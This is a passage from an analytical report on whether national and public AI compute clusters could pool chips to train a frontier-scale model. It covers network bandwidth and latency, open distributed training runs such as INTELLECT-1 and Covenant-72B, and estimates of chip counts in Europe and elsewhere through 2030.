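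For a coalition training a 1-trillion-parameter model, 10 Gbps per site is close to the minimum, and 100 Gbps leaves a comfortable margin. Both are small by data center standards. Microsoft gives each chip at Fairwater an 800 Gbps connection to the others, eight times the 100 Gbps that would comfortably serve a whole national cluster.

### Which one is cheaper

If Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model were trained with 4-bit outer gradients exchanged every 100 steps, each link would carry 288 trillion bits in each direction every 480 seconds, or 0.6 Tbps. One of the 7,500 channels in each link could carry that traffic.

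But it wouldn't make sense for a company that could afford those chips to save money this way. By Epoch AI's rule for how much compute extra replicas require, 23 replicas would need about 1.8 times the compute of one site to train an equally good model. The rule seems too pessimistic for large models, but wasting even 5% of $240 billion of chips and buildings would cost $12 billion, several times the price of the fast network. This probably explains why companies lay fibre for their largest sites despite the research on low-communication training, much of it by Google.

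States can combine the two approaches. Members with clusters a few hundred kilometres apart could lease fibre, synchronize after every step and act as a single replica. Distant members would join as separate replicas over slower links. A coalition of five European states, Canada and Australia might then have three replicas instead of seven, which would probably produce a better model (see the previous section).

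### Google's run across four regions

The best real test of slow links comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Existing internet connections between data centers can usually provide that much, so the team needed no new network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports eight learners, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Each exchange fitted within a single training step, and the run was about as fast as one with all of them in the same data center.

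Douillard also says that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. This is true but unsurprising, because eight sites need one to three minutes at those speeds to average the 16-bit gradients of such a model, and any method that waits for this after every step will be very slow. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The speed relative to a single data center is more informative.

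The team also simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers. With one-second steps, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 198 Gbps for data parallelism and 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit messages. With five-second steps, the figures fell to 40 and 0.17 Gbps. Scaling the 0.84 Gbps figure to 1 trillion parameters, 10-second steps and merges every 100 steps gives about 4 Gbps. The formula above gives 7 Gbps for eight sites, so if anything it overestimates the bandwidth needed.

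### Research networks and undersea cables

Fast networks already connect many public supercomputers. In Europe, GÉANT joins the national research networks that serve universities and computing centres, and other regions have similar backbones. Links of 100 Gbps have been common on such networks for more than a decade, and they carry large, steady flows of data from physics experiments.

On paper, that is enough for the worked example. The exchange would take up 8% of a 100 Gbps link if it were streamed evenly. If it were sent all at once, it would fill the link for 80 seconds out of every 1,000, which other users would notice. The coalition would have to reserve its share for months, and the connection from the backbone to the cluster would have to be as fast as the backbone. Data parallelism at 3.2 Tbps would need 32 such links per site, and therefore dedicated fibre. A private cluster with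 no access to a research network could lease a single channel from a telecoms company.

Undersea cables also have more capacity than the worked example requires. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 Tbps. A Canadian site with a 100 Gbps connection to Europe would use 0.05% of that. Even data parallelism for a 1-trillion-parameter model would need 1.6%, though renting that much could be expensive.

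Undersea cable capacity becomes a barrier at the scale of the ten-gigawatt design, which would need the capacity of thirty such cables between each pair of neighbouring sites. On land, a developer can bury 120 pairs of fibres almost as cheaply as 12, but nobody can add fibres to a cable already on the seabed. A very large run across an ocean would therefore need low-communication training, at least between continents.

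### Latency

Latency would add 0.7 seconds to each exchange in a ring of eight sites with 10,000 kilometres of fibre between neighbours, which are far longer links than any likely coalition would have. A signal takes 50 milliseconds to cross each link, and each piece of the gradient makes 14 hops, seven to collect the sum and seven to deliver it.

That delay is negligible for DiLoCo, since the sites exchange each fragment only once every 1,000 seconds. Data parallelism would lose 0.7 seconds on every 10-second step, about 7%, unless it overlapped the delay with computing. Tensor parallelism, with 400 waits per step as in the first section's example, would lose 20 seconds per step. This is why Microsoft built Fairwater's halls on two floors to shorten the cables between chips, but still put the next site 1,100 kilometres away.

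Latency could still slow training on the fast network. Epoch AI's design allows a quarter of a second per exchange only because it assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's largest were about 60 million. If the largest useful batch were a tenth of what Epoch AI expects, each step would last 0.48 seconds and the 5% allowance would shrink to 24 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes that long to cover the 4,800 kilometres. Laying more fibre would not shorten that delay, so the sites would have to overlap the exchange with computing or accept a slower run.

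Long links are also hard to use at full speed. To keep a 100 Gbps link full when a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the sender must send 1.25 gigabytes before the first acknowledgement comes back. Ordinary internet software often sends much less than that at a time, and it slows down sharply when it detects a lost packet. A coalition that paid for 100 Gbps could get a small fraction of it until its engineers tuned the software at both ends.

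## What the open distributed runs have achieved

Since 2024, a few startups have trained language models over ordinary internet links and published the models with detailed accounts of the training. These open runs lasted weeks or months and used machines owned by different people in different countries, so they ran into problems that simulations leave out. But few had a matching model trained at a single site, so readers have to judge the results against other developers' models, which were trained on different text.

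### INTELLECT-1: thirty contributors on three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes the first open distributed run to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Prime Intellect trained the model on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Thirty contributors supplied the chips, though not all at once. The run began with four machines of eight H100s each and grew to 14 machines, or 112 H100s, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. A national cluster of 10,000 H100s at 30% utilisation would do the same computation in less than six hours.

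The machines used DiLoCo with 8-bit outer gradients and merged every 100 steps, after about 38 minutes of training. The time each merge took depended on how far apart they were:

| Location of the machines | Median time per merge | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 86% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83% |

The links had a nominal speed of 0.5 to 4 Gbps, but for a model of this size, a merge in 469 seconds works out to only about 0.3 Gbps per machine. Connections slowed down suddenly for no apparent reason, and some global merges took twice the median time. Prime Intellect's software therefore kept measuring link speeds and rearranged the ring of machines to avoid the slowest links. The private network that joined the machines also limited speeds between continents.

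New machines joined every few days. Each first had to download the current model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team paused the whole run during the download because, when it had let the other machines continue, the newcomer's first steps showed small jumps in loss. Losing a single machine caused little trouble, and the software dropped it after six seconds without contact. When 4 of 12 machines disappeared at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A coalition of six states with equal numbers of machines would lose the same share if two members left together.

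INTELLECT-1 performed respectably, but at about the level of older models. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, from early 2023, are a fair comparison because they were also trained on 1 trillion tokens, and one is smaller than INTELLECT-1 and the other larger. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B's 35.1% and LLaMA-13B's 46.9%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short description, it scored 72%, below both (78% and 81%). Epoch AI puts its general ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute, and concludes that the distributed training techniques reduced quality only modestly. That seems fair, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training across distant sites from the effect of the training text.

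### INTELLECT-2: sharing out the practice

Prime Intellect used its next model to test reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the successful answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing.

This stage works well over long distances because the machines that write answers don't need to average anything with each other. Each machine receives new parameters, sends back text, and can work at its own pace. The machines can also use a slightly outdated model, because a correct answer is still correct if an older version wrote it. The trainer can therefore learn from these answers while the latest version is in transit. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers from a version up to four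 steps old worked as well as answers from the current one.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) applied this to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The model was trained on 285,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, with the rest in programming. A trusted central cluster did the training, while outside contributors generated 4,096 answers per round, 16 for each of 256 problems. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

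Sending each new 62-gigabyte version of the model took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The answers came from versions at least two steps old, so these transfers hardly delayed the central cluster. Contributors did more than four times as much computing as that cluster, partly because the trainer discarded any problem on which all 16 answers got the same mark. Identical marks give the model no information about which answers are better.

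Anyone could contribute, so Prime Intellect also had to catch people who used a model that needed less computation or cut answers short. Each machine sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answers. A checker could verify the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the machine had written the answer, because it could process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time.

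The logistics worked, but it is doubtful whether the model improved. These are Prime Intellect's own scores:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gain in the table amounts to less than one extra problem. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had little room for improvement after its earlier reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They consider it unclear whether the cause was the decentralised procedure or reinforcement learning methods more generally.

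The second explanation looks more likely to me on the evidence

 so far, because stale answers did no harm in the preliminary test and several of the team's trial runs collapsed for reasons that had nothing to do with distance. But that test used a much smaller model and shorter answers.

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3 in late 2025. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on up to 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The resulting model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025. The software can still generate answers on several clusters, so Prime Intellect probably chose a single cluster for convenience. A startup can rent 512 chips in one place, and one way of running the optimizer congested even the cluster's fast internal network.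 Epoch AI expects the run's success to help make larger decentralized runs possible.

### Bigger models, thinner evidence

The largest model in this literature has 107 billion parameters and is also the least trained, with a run that stopped after 4,000 steps. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training it over 1 Gbps links, 357 times faster than with ordinary data parallelism. Qi works at a subsidiary of the telecoms company China Mobile. The experiment used 160 Nvidia A800 chips, with software that slowed their connections to imitate distance.

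Their method splits the model's layers among machines, compresses the outer gradients and applies them one round late so that the chips never wait. Each saving made the model worse:

| Version | Loss | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.90 | 10 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

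The difference in loss corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 49 to about 67, so it is hard to accept Qi and colleagues' description of it as negligible. Even at the full method's speed, training on 1 trillion tokens would take more than eight years. The experiment shows that the software can handle a model of this size on slow links, but not that anyone can train a good one that way.

Nous Research's Consilience run trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and only approved participants could join. It used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. The company's own optimizer, DeMo, communicates at every step but sends only the most significant changes, accumulating the smaller ones until they are large enough to send. When the developers of Covenant-72B tested the model from the first Consilience run, it scored 24% on MMLU, where guessing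 gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 33% in the same test. Consilience's low score may be due to DeMo, to its training text, which was less selective and included many languages, or to both.

Pluralis Research, which splits models by layer, has trained two models similar in size to INTELLECT-1. One is the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, which was spread over four regions. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis used a network of volunteers to train the other, which has 7.5 billion parameters.

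Pluralis has also measured how little bandwidth training needs when each worker holds a full copy of the model. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight workers that merged their copies every 100 steps. At 200 Mbps, DiLoCo kept the chips busy 53% of the time, while the gossip version with no waiting kept them busy all the time. Training on 1 trillion tokens would take about 29 weeks with DiLoCo and 16 with the gossip version, which gave a slightly worse model. Above 2 Gbps, they recommend plain DiLoCo. That threshold would rise with model size, but national clusters should have far better links than those the gossip methods are meant for.

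### Covenant-72B: open to anyone with eight chips

The strongest result so far came in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* reports a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, and was then the largest of its kind. Anyone with at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, could join without permission, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The blockchain network Bittensor paid them for useful work.

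The run used SparseLoCo and merged every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction, and the message for the whole model to about 2 gigabytes. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds on the merge, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

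The stated link speeds don't fit these figures. *Covenant-72B* gives limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. In a typical round, each participant had to download more than 30 gigabytes of messages from all the others, which would take over eight minutes at that speed. If the limits were meant to be in megabytes per second, the download would take about a minute, close to the reported time. Download speeds would then be about 4 gigabits per second, which is fast for a home but ordinary for a data center.

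Letting strangers join also wasted work. A validator tested a sample of the submitted updates on small batches of text to see whether they lowered the loss. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, which suggested they had copied someone else. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, but the run used updates from only 17. The others served partly as a reserve to replace anyone who left. Counting their discarded work, only about two-thirds of the computing time went into the model.

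Fewer people took part than the team had planned for, so it kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. Late in the run the loss stopped improving, so the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

The table compares the models with ones trained in data centers. The Covenant team ran the tests without worked examples in the prompt, so INTELLECT-1's scores differ from those above. The FLOP figures are 6 × parameters × tokens.

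| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (× 10²³) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | data center | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 0.8 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
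| LLM360 K2 | data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data center | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches K2, which took slightly more compute, and comes close to LLaMA-2-70B, which took nearly twice as much. It is much better than any earlier model trained over the internet. After further training for conversation, it beat K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26% against 19%) but did worse on school mathematics (64% against 79%). But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting training text, which could have made up for any quality lost through the distributed method. The Covenant team warns that the comparison is not controlled.

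### How far behind the frontier

Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as training Covenant-72B. The published settings imply that Covenant's participants together achieved about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and that the run took around 80 days. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would need less than two days for the same run.

Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for Covenant's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and puts it 300 times below a leading data center. That speed is close to the combined peak of all the active participants' chips. Based on the computation that went into training the model, the network was more than 4,000 times slower than the data center.

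The gap might still close, because decentralized runs have been growing faster than frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralized runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, decentralized runs would catch up around mid-2031.

The latest runs don't support the faster trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later, which implies growth of roughly fivefold a year. At that pace the gap would stay the same. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but growing 20-fold a year is easier from a handful of chips than from a hundred.

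Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth will be what stops these projects. By its estimate, stronger compression could have let INTELLECT-1's network handle a model eight times larger, and so about 64 times the compute, if the chips had been there. It doubts that volunteers will find enough chips, and looks at two earlier networks to see how many people might contribute:

- Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days that would make about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the original GPT-4 class of models needed.
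- Bitcoin's network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These comparisons suggest that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, so the fast growth could last another three to six years. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and the companies that can afford the most AI chips have no reason to lend them out for a less efficient kind of training. Kryś and colleagues add that protein simulations are a very different workload, so Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI.

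At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, delivered slightly less computing power than 10,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. A single mid-sized national cluster can therefore do more AI training than Folding@home could have done.

Donors can also supply more computing power than crowds. In September 2026, Open Athena announced an open run on chips donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and was due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens on 1 December. The full run would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times Covenant-72B's total but only a two-hundredth of Grok 4's.

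### What carries over to national clusters

The open runs are strong evidence that distance and borders don't rule out a pooled run. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B trained for weeks or months over mediocre network links, while participants joined and left. INTELLECT-1 merged up to 14 copies of its model and Covenant-72B up to 20, more than most coalitions would need.

Each copy of the model in the open runs trained on a machine with about eight chips. A bigger site would compute faster, so communication would take up a larger share of its time. INTELLECT-1's machines took about 23 seconds per step. With a hundred times as many chips and the same batch, a site would finish the 100 steps between merges in 23 seconds instead of 38 minutes. If each merge still took 469 seconds, the chips would be idle 95% of the time. A 100 Gbps link would cut the merge to under two seconds, but a coalition can't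 assume that links like those in the open runs would be fast enough.

Each of the two runs also used a single family of Nvidia chips, so neither tested the mix of chips that several governments would bring. Covenant-72B could replace a participant within one round because others were waiting to join for pay, but a coalition of five states would have no replacement waiting. Covenant-72B's updates also passed through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company, and a coalition worried about dependence on the United States would want to replace that storage.

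INTELLECT-2's division of labour may be the most useful example for states with little computing power. A cluster too small or too slow to train a full copy of the model could still generate answers for reinforcement learning, as long as it can run the model. It would need only a modest network connection. If its government withdrew, the other clusters would have fewer answers per hour but could continue training without interruption.

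## Whether national clusters add up to a frontier-scale run

About eight well-run sites could train one model over leased lines and lose at most a third of their compute. Working out whether states own enough chips to make this worthwhile is mostly multiplication, but the inputs are hard to establish. Developers rarely disclose the size of their runs, published chip counts differ more than tenfold, and many of the chips in a country are outside its government's control.

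### How big the largest runs are

In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken it. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on New York Times figures, puts Astra's training compute at fifty million times the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used for GPT-1, or about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A frontier model may need far less compute than that. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, these include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

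In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Nesov also guesses that training methods found in 2026 make each FLOP about three times as effective. If so, a developer who knows these methods could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, while one who doesn't would still need about 3 × 10²⁶.

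A coalition could therefore aim to match either the largest run, at about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or the compute behind a typical 2026 Claude model, at 10²⁶ FLOP or less. With the smaller amount, the coalition's model would be as good as Claude only if its methods were as good as Anthropic's.

The largest sites well exceed what either target requires. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus first, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Tennessee leads by computing speed, and Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At full capacity, Colossus 2 could repeat the Astra run in about a month. Owners usually divide such sites among many jobs, so the leading companies could train much larger models if they chose to.

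### Europe's chips

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the beginning of 2026. Suppose all of them worked on one model for 100 days, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 33% utilisation, slightly better than the 30% in earlier examples:

123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.33 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 70% of Grok 4's total and about 40% of Astra's. Training on eight sites reduces the effective compute by a factor of 1.5, to 2.3 × 10²⁶. At that rate, Europe would need nearly 13 months to match Astra, even if every chip on the continent were used only for this run.

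No coalition would get every chip. Half of the machine time would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a fifth would provide about 5 × 10²⁵. By RAND's count, then, Europe could train a model the size of a typical Claude model if it devoted half its AI computing to the run for three months, but it would fall far short of the largest run.

The sum also leaves out experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that these take a lot of developers' compute. A coalition that reserved all its compute for one run would have to guess the best training recipe or take it from someone else.

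### Seven public supercomputers

RAND's count covers all of Europe, but the machines that public institutions already operate are more relevant to a pooled run between states. The table lists the AI chips in seven of these machines, leaving out recent upgrades. The GH200 combines an H100 with an ordinary processor, so it counts as one H100. Older chips are converted by their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so an Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100 and an AMD MI250X as about 0.39.

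| Machine | Country | Main AI chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 | 6.8 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 | 3.1 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 | 1.5 |
| LUMI | Finland | 11,912 MI250X | 4,600 | 1.3 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 | 1.3 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 13,824 A100 | 4,400 | 1.3 |
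| Jean Zay | France | 1,456 H100 and older chips | 1,800 | 0.5 |
| All seven | | | 55,500 | 15.8 |

Together, the seven machines could do 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after the discount for training across multiple sites. JUPITER alone could do 6.8 × 10²⁵, with no discount because it is a single site. Adding six machines in six other countries would therefore raise effective compute by only about half.

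Jean Zay, the smallest machine, is barely worth including. It would increase the total by 3.4%, but by Epoch AI's rule, adding a seventh replica reduces quality by about 3%. Jean Zay would be more useful generating answers for reinforcement learning.

Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double these totals. But LUMI and Leonardo have no hardware for the 8-bit format developers use in training, so they would slow the other clusters down or need separate treatment. Private developers can also train in 8-bit, so it wouldn't narrow the gap between them and a coalition.

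Climate scientists, physicists and chemists already compete for time on these machines, and I expect a coalition would get closer to a fifth of that time than half. After the discount, a fifth of the time on all seven machines would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but less than a fortieth of Astra's total.

### A coalition beyond Europe

Adding Asia and Canada would roughly double the total from Europe's public machines. The figures below are from around the end of 2025, and some of these governments have bought more chips since.

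India's national AI programme offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds, perhaps 30,000 H100-equivalents. Most belong to private cloud companies, and the government subsidises their use. South Korea's government paid for about 13,000 chips in 2025, mostly B200s, or roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents. Private cloud companies hold these too. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, and Canada's public research clusters have about 2,000 H100s. Together with the seven European machines, the total is about 119,500 H100-equivalents.

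The Gulf states could in principle contribute more than everyone else combined. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each to G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for a total of about 160,000 H100-equivalents. These approvals allow the purchases but don't guarantee them, and the US government can attach conditions.

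The table gives the compute available in 100 days, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. Every figure uses the same 1.5-fold discount, which slightly overstates the compute of the larger coalitions because they would have more than eight sites.

| Group | H100-equivalents | All machine time | After discount | Half the time | A fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Europe (RAND) | 123,000 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
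| Seven public machines | 55,500 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The seven, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada | 119,500 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with the Gulf licences | 279,500 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

None of these groups reaches Astra's 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even with all of their machine time and no discount. The largest coalition would exceed Grok 4's training compute if it ran nothing else on its machines for 100 days.

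Most of the capacity in the huge data centers now going up in some of these countries is for foreign companies, which is a reason not to add it to the national clusters. Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, twice RAND's count for all of Europe, and 2 million by January 2028. G42 owns it, but the user is OpenAI. At Sines in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns a site that had about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and the user is Microsoft.

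Epoch AI's data also lists G42 as a user of Lake Mariner, a site in New York State. Chips there may do work for Abu Dhabi, but they are subject to American law, so they would be of little use to a coalition trying to depend less on the United States.

A host government has some leverage over a leased site, such as control of its electricity supply and permits. But seizing the chips would break the contract and probably end the supply of new ones. Buying computing time from the tenant is more realistic, though it would make the coalition an ordinary cloud customer. South Korea's plans are similarly split between government and companies. Nvidia has promised the country more than 260,000 chips. The government expects about 50,000, and the rest are for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

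### Why the counts disagree

Anyone who looks up how many AI chips a country has will find numbers that can't all be right if they measure the same thing:

| Source | Date | Count in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | October 2025 | United States 1,079,000; China 231,000; rest of the G7 79,000 |
| Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | early 2026 | United States 1.4 million; Europe 123,000 |
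| Epoch AI, large sites | March 2026 | 5.2 million worldwide |
| Epoch AI, chip sales | late 2025 | 15.7 million worldwide |

Estimates of total compute differ most by whether they count clusters or chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains that Epoch AI bases its worldwide total on financial reports and analysts' estimates of chip sales, so it includes chips in small data centers that nobody has catalogued. *Largest AI Data Center*, a method note for Epoch AI's data, gives a later total of 20.2 million H100 equivalents for all AI chips sold through 2025, and says the large sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only 26% of that.

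RAND's American count is too low to be a full inventory. In Epoch AI's data, four sites (New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and the two Colossus sites) held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the turn of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 American sites at 2.5 million. The Oxford figures in Abecassis and colleagues look low for the same reason. Both sources probably count publicly known clusters, so their figures are suitable for comparing countries only if the missing chips are distributed in roughly the same proportions as the counted ones.

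Conversion adds a smaller difference. At the 8-bit precision that Epoch AI uses, LUMI would count as about 2,300 H100-equivalents instead of 4,600. (Epoch AI also reports 15.7 gigawatts for the 99 data centers it tracks. That is electrical power, and has nothing to do with the 15.7 million chips.)

If RAND's count misses most American chips, it may miss most European ones too. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the EU's share of the world total at 5%. That share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about a million, which is eight times RAND's figure and enough for three Astra-sized runs in 100 days before any discount. This is a rough guess, since the 5% may also come from a count of known clusters.

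But I doubt the chips missing from lists of clusters would help a coalition much. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The missing chips are likely to be in those companies' cloud regions, serving customers. Public supercomputers are the easiest to find, so the count of state-controlled chips is probably much more accurate than the count for Europe as a whole.

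### The sum for 2030

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have around 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, counting all confirmed and likely projects, and the United States to have at least 19.4 million. Europe's stock would grow 26-fold and America's 14-fold, so the United States would have about 6 times as much as Europe, down from about 11 times. The 2030 figures aren't quite comparable, because the American one is a minimum while the European one assumes that likely projects get built.

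In 100 days, 3.2 million H100-equivalents could do 9.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 6.1 × 10²⁷ after the discount. That is nearly seven times the Astra run, but the frontier will have moved by then. The table starts from 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 and projects the largest run at the start of 2030 for four rates of growth:

| Yearly growth of the largest run | Basis for the rate | Largest run, early 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with all of Europe, pooled |
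|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | trend in frontier training since 2020 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 18 times larger |
| 3.3× | growth of the largest single site since 2024 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 5 times larger |
| 2.6× | growth of world computing capacity in the past year | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 times larger |
| 1.9× | the rate at which Europe would keep up | 6.1 × 10²⁷ | equal |

The first row is hard to believe because a run of 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy all 19.4 million American chips in RAND's count for 200 days, leaving none for experiments or customers. But that count is a minimum, and American companies have been adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, sixteen times RAND's count for Europe at the start of the year.

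Another projection, Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest run at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. It predates Anthropic's disclosure and assumed a 2026 model took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the later figures may also be too high. Even if they were three times too high, the 2028 run would be slightly larger than any run Europe could manage in 2030.

The European total also includes leased sites such as Sines, which should have 470,000 H100-equivalents by late 2027, or 15% of RAND's figure for the whole continent in 2030. The EU's own programme is a better guide to publicly backed capacity. Sieker describes 19 "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, in addition to the five gigafactories with at least 100,000 each. If the EU builds everything at those sizes, it will have 975,000 H100-equivalents.

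The five gigafactories could do 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's discount for five sites would reduce this to about 1.05 × 10²⁷, slightly more than Astra took. Adding the 19 smaller sites would raise the total to only about 1.5 × 10²⁷, because the discount is much larger for 24 replicas than for five. If the largest run grows as fast as the largest site has, companies will pass that level around spring 2027. An EU run in early 2030 would then be nearly three years behind.

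### What keeping pace would take

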